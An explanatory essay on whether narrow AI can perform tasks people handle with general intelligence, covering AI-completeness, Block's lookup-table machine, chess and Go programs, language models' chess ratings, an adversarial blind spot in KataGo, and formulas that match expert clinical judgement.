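# Whether narrow AI can do complex tasks for which people use general intelligence

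## What narrow AI and general intelligence mean, and the inference in dispute

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or reading mammograms. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and people are the usual example. A machine that matched people across most or all cognitive tasks would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary. Today's general-purpose models fall between a chess program and an AGI. Most are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one.

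People do many hard tasks by drawing on broad knowledge and judgement. A translator uses what she knows about the world to decide what an ambiguous sentence means, and a driver guesses what the child on the pavement is about to do. Clever people have inferred from this that a machine would need the same breadth to do certain tasks, which quite limited programs later did. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, recalled the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring. Alexander remarked that for decades AI had kept surprising people by how much it could do without general intelligence. His remark is an impression rather than a count, and it leaves out the tasks that narrow systems failed at as everyone expected.

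### The inference

Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People use general intelligence to do a certain task.
2. So the task requires general intelligence.
3. So any machine that does the task has general intelligence.

The inference from 2 to 3 is valid. If nothing can do the task without general intelligence, then anything that does the task must have it, and a machine that lacks it will fail.

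The inference from 1 to 2 fails because 1 describes how people do something, while 2 is a claim about every possible way of doing it. A child learns long division with language, attention and a patient teacher, but a pocket calculator does it with none of these. People also bring general intelligence to everything they do, even tic-tac-toe, because it is what they have. So the fact that they use it for a given task doesn't show whether the task requires it.

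The inference probably feels natural because it works fairly well for people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, and that this does not hold for AI. Someone who translates contracts well can probably also summarise one, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

A weaker version of the inference still holds. If people use broad knowledge to do a task, and decades of attempts by narrower means have failed, that is some evidence that the task needs breadth. But this evidence covers only the methods people have tried so far, and one new method can overturn it.

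### What makes a system narrow

A counterexample to the inference has to be a machine that does the task and lacks general intelligence, so whether a machine qualifies depends on where narrow AI ends. LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI, defines a narrow AI as one that can operate only in a relatively limited domain, and contrasts it with a system that can learn a broad range of tasks. Its entry adds that the distinction is a matter of degree, and that large language models are fairly general but less so than people. That seems right, but it raises the question of what the degrees measure.

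One could judge how narrow a system is by counting the tasks it does for its users. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did one, and so does a translation service. One could instead look at how broad the system's training data is. The translation service then looks much less narrow, because it learned from texts about law, cooking, football and everything else that people translate.

A third option is to ask how well the system learns new tasks. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, takes this approach by comparing two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. On this view, generality depends more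 on how much a system can learn than on what it already knows. The AI researcher François Chollet also makes learning central to his definition of intelligence.

If learning is the measure of generality, a method can be more general than the finished program it produces. Deep Blue could not even play checkers. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was also a specialist, but a variant of its algorithm went on to break records in chess, and the same algorithm did very well at Atari video games. As the supplement says, none of these systems would get milk from the shop, but AlphaGo's method is clearly more general than Deep Blue's, even where each trained program plays a single game.

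Large language models are broad by the first two measures, but people dispute whether they are broad by the third. The Yale Review quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Nobody can settle the dispute by calculation because, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their supplement, there is no mature formal theory of generality.

People usually call an AI system narrow if its makers built or trained it for one task or a few closely related ones. This definition is useful as long as we remember that a narrow system may still have broad knowledge. For example, a narrow translation system trained on very broad data shows that translation doesn't require an all-round intelligence. Translation may still require broad knowledge, since the system may have picked up much of that knowledge from its data.

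People often use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI, which causes confusion because the philosopher John Searle used the phrase differently. His "strong AI" is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and his "weak AI" is the thesis that computers are useful for simulating and studying minds. This distinction concerns understanding and consciousness, not the range of tasks a machine can do, so a machine that did every human task could still lack a mind in Searle's sense.

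### AI-complete tasks

The second step of the inference would hold for any task that provably has no narrow solution. AI researchers call tasks they suspect are of this kind "AI-complete". The term, usually credited to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s, is modelled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

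People who compare AI-complete problems to NP-complete ones hope that solving one would solve artificial intelligence. But mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete, whereas people first used "AI-complete" to mean that a problem was terribly hard. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes two early uses in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave vision and natural language as examples, because all attempts to solve them so far had foundered on the context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. In 1992 an encyclopedia of artificial intelligence argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. The first argument is the weaker, evidential version of the inference and the second is close to the full version, but neither is a proof.

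The mathematician Timothy Chow (2007) offered a sharper version in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Chow calls a problem AI-complete if the methods used to produce something that solves it would also produce something that solves any problem requiring intelligence. Only the method of making the solver has to carry over to other problems, not the solver itself. Tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete, because programmers know how to make a perfect player and the method gives no clue how to produce original mathematics. Chow thought Othello was not AI-complete either, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is.

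Under this definition, it is easier to show that a task is not AI-complete than to show that it is. One solution whose methods don't carry over to other tasks is enough to rule a task out. To show that a task is AI-complete, one would have to show that *every* method of solving it carries over, including methods that nobody has thought of. Otherwise a task would count as AI-complete merely because the first method to solve it happened to be general.

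Yampolskiy tried to define AI-completeness formally, using a "human oracle", an imaginary function that takes a string of text and returns whatever answer all human minds combined could give. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if every other AI problem converts into it in polynomial time. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The proof is that the judge can put any problem the oracle can solve to the machine as a question and expect the oracle's answer in reply. Chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position on a standard board can hold far too little information to encode arbitrary questions.

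The proof works because the judge may ask anything. That makes the result nearly true by construction, so we can infer little from it about tasks with limits on them, which include most tasks that people want done. Yampolskiy's own treatment of question answering shows how much the limits matter. He classes it as AI-complete when follow-up questions depend on the earlier conversation, but considers stand-alone questions to have been already within reach of IBM's Watson, the quiz-playing system that beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*. The paper lists machine translation only as a likely candidate, without a proof, and it is not obvious how a proof would go. Translating a question yields the same question in another language, not its answer. Perhaps someone could contrive sentences whose correct translation depends on the answer to an arbitrary problem, but the resulting proof would apply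 to perfect translation of every possible text, which no human translator achieves.

In practice, people mostly call a problem "AI-complete" to convey how hard it seems, according to the reference entry *AI-complete*. In 2022, for example, image generators could not reliably put the right objects in the right relations, and a reader of Scott Alexander's blog, quoted in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, wrote that truly solving this "seems AI-complete to me". The two bet on five prompts, one of which described a library scene in stained glass, where a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for three of the five prompts. He claimed victory within months, but an independent evaluation went against him, and later models also fell short. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*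 (Alexander, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 4o finally met the terms. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that the underlying problem was solved.

So no one could tell from the label whether five correct pictures counted as "truly solving" anything. And since ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, the result doesn't show whether a system built only for pictures could have done the same.

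### The lookup table

No task of limited length strictly requires general intelligence, as a thought experiment in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows. Block, a philosopher, imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers writes out every possible typed conversation of an hour or less in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge replies, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The judge could even explain a new card game and then play it with the machine, because the programmers will have written that conversation too. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to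 the programmers.

Block was arguing against the theory that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for sensible behaviour. Philosophers have disputed his diagnosis of the machine. A reply called *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. This dispute hardly matters for the inference from human methods to machine requirements, because people use general intelligence for open conversation if they use it for anything, and Block describes a conceivable machine that converses by looking things up.

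The table would be too large to build in practice. Block took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposed (arbitrarily, as he said) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at around 10^80.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) instead calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. Speech at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits of information per word, carries some 16.7 bits a second, so each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. Shieber calculated that a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit of space far smaller than an atom),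 would be enough for about 37 seconds of talk. Making its radius ten times larger would add just over half a second. Allowing for the time that signals need to cross the store reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would be enough for less than six seconds.

Block anticipated the objection. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He also suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as using a smaller vocabulary or storing conversations as a branching tree instead of separately, but admitted that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

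Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that a task strictly requires general intelligence, but Shieber's arithmetic shows that this settles little about machines anyone could build. Block extended the idea from conversation to a robot with a table covering every possible sensory input, so it also applies to chess, translation and driving through a city. If a narrow system could do *every* task in principle, then what is possible in principle doesn't distinguish one task from another. A real system has limited memory and time, and it has to handle situations that nobody wrote down in advance. Whether that takes general intelligence or something much more modest may well differ from task to task, and the way to find out is to look at what people have built.

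One success by a narrow system refutes the claim that a task requires general intelligence, even if many people found the claim obvious. So the first question about any task is whether a narrow system has done it.

However, a system can pass a test without being able to do the whole task. If the test leaves out the awkward cases, it may leave out exactly the part for which people need broad knowledge, much as stand-alone quiz questions leave out the hard part of conversation. So it also matters whether the system performed at human level under real conditions. Here, a task means one defined piece of work, as distinct from a job, which is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for the result. A program can match a radiologist at finding tumours in images without being able to do the radiologist's job.

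The remaining question is whether the narrow system still beats general-purpose models. The answer matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to build. But a narrow system that has been overtaken still counts against the inference, because it did the task well without general intelligence. The inference has not yet been tested on tasks that no machine except a general-purpose model has ever done.

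## Chess and Go

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the world champion, and that computer had very little in common with a human intellect.

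In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that programs that could beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", not just chess programs, and that they might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, had studied how experts differ from programs. Experts see at a glance what kind of position they face and what kind of strategy it calls for, while the programs of the day searched through long lists of possible moves. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best human players without this ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts, and he persuaded Hofstadter.

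Hearst seems to have been right about how experts play, but it was a mistake to conclude that nothing could play as well in another way. In 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong". He has also written that we learned from Deep Blue's victory that chess is more mechanical than we had realised. That's a fair lesson, but only in hindsight, since nobody in 1979 had a test that would have separated the mechanical tasks from the others.

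### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue had the same design as most chess programs since the 1950s. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes this design as two functions. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores how good each resulting position is.

Suppose White has two moves to choose from and the program looks ahead one move and one reply. It scores positions in pawns, so +1 means White is better off by about a pawn.

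- White brings out a knight. Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +0.4 and +0.2.
- White takes a pawn with the queen. Black's first reply traps the queen, which leads to a position worth −8. Black also has other replies, which the program has not examined yet.

The program assumes that Black will choose whatever is worst for White, so the knight move is worth +0.2, the lower of its two scores. The queen move is worth −8 at most, even though it wins a pawn at first. The program therefore plays the knight move. This method, which assumes that each side picks its own best option on its turn, is called minimax.

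The program also doesn't need to look at Black's other replies to the queen move. Even if one of them would leave White far ahead, Black can trap the queen instead, so the move still isn't worth playing. Skipping such branches is called alpha-beta pruning. It saves work without changing which move the search selects.

Pruning greatly reduces the number of move sequences a program has to examine. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so six moves by each side make 35^12, or roughly 3.4 × 10^18, possible sequences. A machine that examined 200 million a second would need more than 500 years. In the best case, where the program always tries the strongest moves first, pruning leaves about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, which would take 18 seconds. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but good ones get close enough for deep search to be practical.

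In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, said that IBM added special chess chips to this scheme. General-purpose processors ran the first part of the search and the chips ran the rest. The 1997 machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead, though it followed some lines to 20 pairs or more. Grandmasters helped choose a library of opening moves, so the machine didn't have to work out the start of the game from scratch. They also played against it to find its weaknesses.

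Kasparov won the first match, in 1996, although Deep Blue took one of the six games. For the rematch, Campbell said, the team roughly doubled the machine's speed and added features to the chips so they could recognise more patterns and evaluate positions more accurately. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Campbell had thought a drawn match more likely.

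Deep Blue beat the world champion over a full match, which is about as close to real conditions as chess gets. Six games are a small sample, and IBM declined to play a third match, so one could doubt from that evidence alone that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Later chess programs have removed any doubt that machines can outplay the best humans.

Deep Blue could do very little else, even with chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, listed some elementary questions that it could not answer:

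- If a bishop is on a black square now, will it ever be on a white one?
- Is there a position in which White could give checkmate if it were White's move, and Black could if it were Black's?
- What is checkmate?

A child who has played for a week can answer the last question. Davis added that the machine had no idea of strategies or tactics, which may be a little too strong, since IBM built patterns into the chips. But these patterns only fed into a score, and the machine could use them only to choose a move.

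### Learning to judge positions

After 1997, one could still think that only brute speed let a program do without general intelligence, and that a game too big for brute speed would require it. Go seemed to be such a game, because it has far more legal moves per turn than chess and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck at around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought a program as good as the best professionals was at least a decade away.

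Two changes of method brought Go programs to the level of the best human players. The first, in 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search. The program samples possible continuations, averages how they turn out, and spends more of its time on the moves that are doing well, instead of trying every move and scoring the results with a formula. The second was using neural networks to guide the sampling and evaluate positions. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, combined the two and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016.

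AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these numbers to select which moves to explore, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the games' results. The improved network strengthens the search, so the next batch of games provides better training data.

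In a 1,000-game chess match whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but made up for this by choosing better which positions to examine.

Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adding a small neural network to judge positions, replacing handwritten formulas. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for a search over millions of positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that the search is still largely classical.

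DeepMind then built a chess program that plays without search. In 2024 its researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the positions and moves. To play, the network estimates how good each legal move is and picks the best, without working through any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Search still contributed to this result, because Stockfish had used it to produce the 15 billion scores in the training data.

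Narrow AI can play chess very well in several ways, some of which look rather like what Hearst said experts do. DeepMind's transformer chooses moves by recognising the type of position, but it can't discuss poetry. Hofstadter's forecast would therefore have failed even if computers had never become fast enough for Deep Blue's approach. AlphaZero's method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it relies on exact rules and a clear winner, which fits Chow's conjecture that games of this kind aren't AI-complete.

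In April 2026 Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3652 on a list that ranks chess programs, and Leela Chess Zero, an open project built on AlphaZero's ideas, had 3444. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882. A player rated D points above another has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point, so a lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76% and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. People and programs get their ratings from different pools of opponents, so the formula can't be applied directly to the gap between them, but nobody thinks the best human players still have a chance in a normal match.

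### General-purpose models at chess

Language models can answer all of Davis's questions easily, yet they play much worse than the programs that can't.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., December 2025) reports on more than 50 language models, most of which could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training for reasoning won 0.7% of these games on average. They mostly lost because they failed to produce a valid move in the required format, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. Reasoning models won 45%. The researchers then tested the most promising models against a chess program with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned the highest rating, about 758, which is only slightly above that of the average Chess.com player.

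Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several models in 32 games each against eight engines. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a rating of 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. A hobby leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer models. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on it with a rating of 2243, based on only 13 games.

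| Model | Rating | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low) | 758 | Chess.com | Kolasani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 2071 | Lichess blitz | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2201 | Lichess blitz | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | Lichess Classical | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | Lichess Classical | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
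| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | Lichess Classical | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |

The first and last rows use different scales and set-ups, so the gap between them doesn't show a gain of 1,500 points in a year. The hobby leaderboard rates o3 at 1334, so on that scale the improvement is closer to 900 points, with wide margins of error at both ends. The tests can also give the same model different ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same reasoning setting, gets 2071 in one and 1587 in the other.

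Findings about how well language models play chess also go out of date quickly. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, July 2026) found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates weak amateurs. The hobby leaderboard now places 20 entries above Maia-1100, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry. One of them is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that predicts the next move without written reasoning and still outranks many later models.

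The best general-purpose models now play like strong club players. On the scale Bhaskar and colleagues used, the median grandmaster is rated 2730, and by the Elo formula Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about 5 points in 100 games against such a player. Google, which makes the Gemini models, wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* in August 2025 that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading general-purpose model "without a doubt". The later ratings give no reason to think this has changed.

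Models struggle partly because they have trouble keeping track of the board. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran matches between ten leading models of early 2026, which received the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves. The models played about equally well in the opening, where they can use well-known moves, but differed more in the middle of the game. The weaker ones also attempted more illegal moves as the game went on. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tested models on 100 newly generated positions that they could not have memorised. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model found the right move in less than 40% of them, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of a somewhat harder sample.

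Kelly (2026), in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that language models choose moves by pattern recognition and a kind of intuition, much as people do, rather than by calculating millions of positions. If that's right, the systems that play most like Hearst's experts are general-purpose, roughly as Hofstadter expected, but they are not the systems that can beat any human player.

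In all these results, the models chose their own moves. A model that can run software could instead run Stockfish, a free chess engine, and pass on its moves. It would then play at Stockfish's level, but the result would measure Stockfish's ability rather than the model's. A model could also write its own engine. The methods are well documented, so a good coding model could probably write one that plays far better than the model itself does. That would be an impressive feat of general-purpose programming, but a narrow system would still be choosing the moves.

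Bhaskar and colleagues' system, QUEEN, connects a small language model to a chess network from the Leela project, so that the language model can use the network's internal representation of the board while it writes. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, almost the level of the median grandmaster, with about a thousandth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the leading models. Much of its strength comes from the chess network. When the researchers replaced that network with a written list of the pieces, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514.

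QUEEN can also explain its moves, but general-purpose models still give better explanations. An AI judge scored how accurately each system used chess concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave QUEEN 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. People who want an explanation may well prefer a general-purpose model, even though a specialist still finds stronger moves.

### What Deep Blue's critics and defenders said

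Davis agreed that chess programs had disproved Hofstadter's prediction as literally stated, but thought Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because people can step outside a game and think about it from a higher level. Kasparov did this in the 1996 match, which he won, when he worked out where Deep Blue was weak and steered the games toward those weaknesses. Davis wrote before Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch, which removed this piece of evidence. But he had already argued that even if a later machine overcame this human advantage within chess, a reasoner that can abstract would still be immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one that can't.

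Davis may well be right about what abstraction is good for in general, but Hofstadter's prediction was about what it takes to win at chess. One can accept Davis's claim and still conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

Others tried to save the link between chess and intelligence by denying that Deep Blue really played chess. They said it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves and understood nothing. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) thought this was a bad argument. He too had been wrong about the match, telling his students a year earlier that computers were many years from challenging the best players.

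McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others she has studied. To her, the right one just comes to mind, and we call that insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it go through all 10,000 and would call it blind. To say that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess, he wrote, is like saying that an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent, since it knew a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area.

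McDermott thought that Deep Blue lacked intelligence in the fuller sense, because it couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. It still won without the breadth that Hofstadter had expected chess to require, whether or not its search counts as thinking.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The most serious doubt about these successes came from Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program in the AlphaZero tradition that plays far above human level. Their attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. The attacker won without playing Go well, and human amateurs beat it easily.

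The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a huge group that a decent human player would have defended. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server.

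In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested three defences, each time training a new attacker against the improved program:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the trap to its training. The new attacker won 91% of its games.
- The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The next attacker won 81%.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The attacker won 78%.

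Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new ones, and most of the effective new attacks were variations on the same ring. Chess engines have a similar but milder weakness. In some blocked positions, Stockfish reports a winning advantage for the side with extra pieces, although a person can see that those pieces will never break through.

This changes what "superhuman" means for a program like KataGo. Without general intelligence, it beats professionals who play normally, which is the task people had in mind when they called Go a test of intelligence. But it isn't reliably better than people against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes. When others have a reason to attack a narrow system, its performance against such opponents matters more than its performance in normal use.

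The attacks also restore some support for Davis's point about abstraction. Pelrine could look at a strange pattern in another player's games, understand why it worked and use it himself. But the attacking program that first found the blind spot was as narrow as KataGo. The ability KataGo most clearly lacks is learning from a defeat. A person who had lost a large group inside a ring would probably start to watch for rings within a game or two, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

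## Expert judgement by formula, from psychiatric diagnosis to breast screening

Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, but much expert work has neither. A psychologist deciding whether a patient is psychotic works from a file of loosely related facts, and so does a judge guessing whether a defendant will come back for trial. Simple formulas were already matching experts at parts of this kind of work in the 1950s, when chess programs still played like beginners, even though the work seems to call for broad knowledge and good judgement.

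### Clinicians against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. Grove and Meehl later called them clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Both methods can start from the same facts, including ones that only a person could have gathered, such as an interviewer's ratings, but they combine those facts differently.

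Meehl found around 20 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement on questions such as which students would do well and which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did about as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. By 1965 he knew of only one study in which the clinicians did better, and another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, soon disputed that one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with predictions made by mechanical methods, such as formulas. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half the studies, the two performed about equally well.

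A near tie may not be a strong reason to replace a psychologist with an equation, but it shows that the prediction doesn't require general intelligence. The equation contains no information about people beyond a few numbers and the weight given to each.

### Choosing students with a formula

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, showed how crude these equations can be. One of its examples compares two graduate school applicants, here called Ana and Ben, to judge who looks more promising. Ana scored 750 on the GRE, a standard admissions test, and has a grade average of 3.3 out of 4. Ben scored 680 and has an average of 3.7.

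Adding the raw numbers would be useless, because the test scores are so much larger that the grades would hardly count. The formula first has to put both on a common scale, by working out how far each number lies above or below the average applicant's. Suppose that the average applicant scores 650 on the test and has a grade average of 3.5, and that the standard deviations (the typical distances from the average) are 75 and 0.25. With equal weights, the formula is then:

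score = (GRE − 650)/75 + (grades − 3.5)/0.25

- Ana gets 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53.
- Ben gets 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20.

Ben comes out ahead. If the school counted the test twice as heavily as the grades, Ana would win by 1.87 to 1.60, so the weights can decide a close case. The standard way to choose them is regression, which finds the weights that would have best predicted the results of past students.

Dawes tested several formulas for predicting how well psychology students at the University of Oregon would do, based on their test scores, their grades and how selective their colleges were. He compared the predictions with ratings that the students' teachers gave them some years later, using correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings. The formula with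 weights set by regression had a correlation of 0.38, and the one with equal weights had 0.48.

The committee's figure is shaky, since Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for it. Oregon had also admitted every student in the sample, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If the committee was good at spotting hopeless applicants, these numbers wouldn't show it. But Dawes found much the same pattern elsewhere:

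| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

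### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

Some of the formulas in the table imitate judges. Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinical psychologists to say which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, based on 11 scores from a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he then built a formula that predicted that psychologist's answers from the scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Even so, 26 of the 29 formulas matched those diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did.

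The usual explanation is that the formula is consistent. A psychologist may have a sensible policy, such as giving more weight to one score than another, but apply it unevenly because she is tired or still thinking about the last patient. The formula applies that policy the same way every time, so two patients with the same scores always get the same answer.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested how much the experts' weights mattered. For each problem, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, constrained only so that each fact counted in the right direction. Better grades, for example, always helped. On average, these formulas did about as well as the ones that imitated experts, and equal weights did better still. So most of the benefit seems to come from adding up the facts the same way every time, with the experts' weights contributing little beyond the right direction.

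Adding also helps because errors partly cancel. A test may catch someone on a bad day, and a high grade average may reflect easy courses. These errors have little to do with each other, so they tend to average out in the sum, while whatever the two measures share adds up. If *m* standardised measures each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *c* with one another, their sum has this correlation with the outcome:

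*mr* / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*c*)

If three unrelated measures each have a correlation of 0.3 with an outcome, their sum has a correlation of 0.52 with it. This falls to 0.41 if the measures also have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, because they then partly repeat the same information. Either way, the sum predicts the outcome better than any one measure.

Fine-tuning the weights often adds little. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated measures double and another counts the second double, their scores still have a correlation of 0.8. Regression can even do worse than equal weights, as it did at Oregon, because weights that closely fit a small group of past students partly fit chance features of that group.

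Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and formulas that imitated them were right about 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios in the data and found that most of the formulas now beat their loan officers. Dawes added that predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

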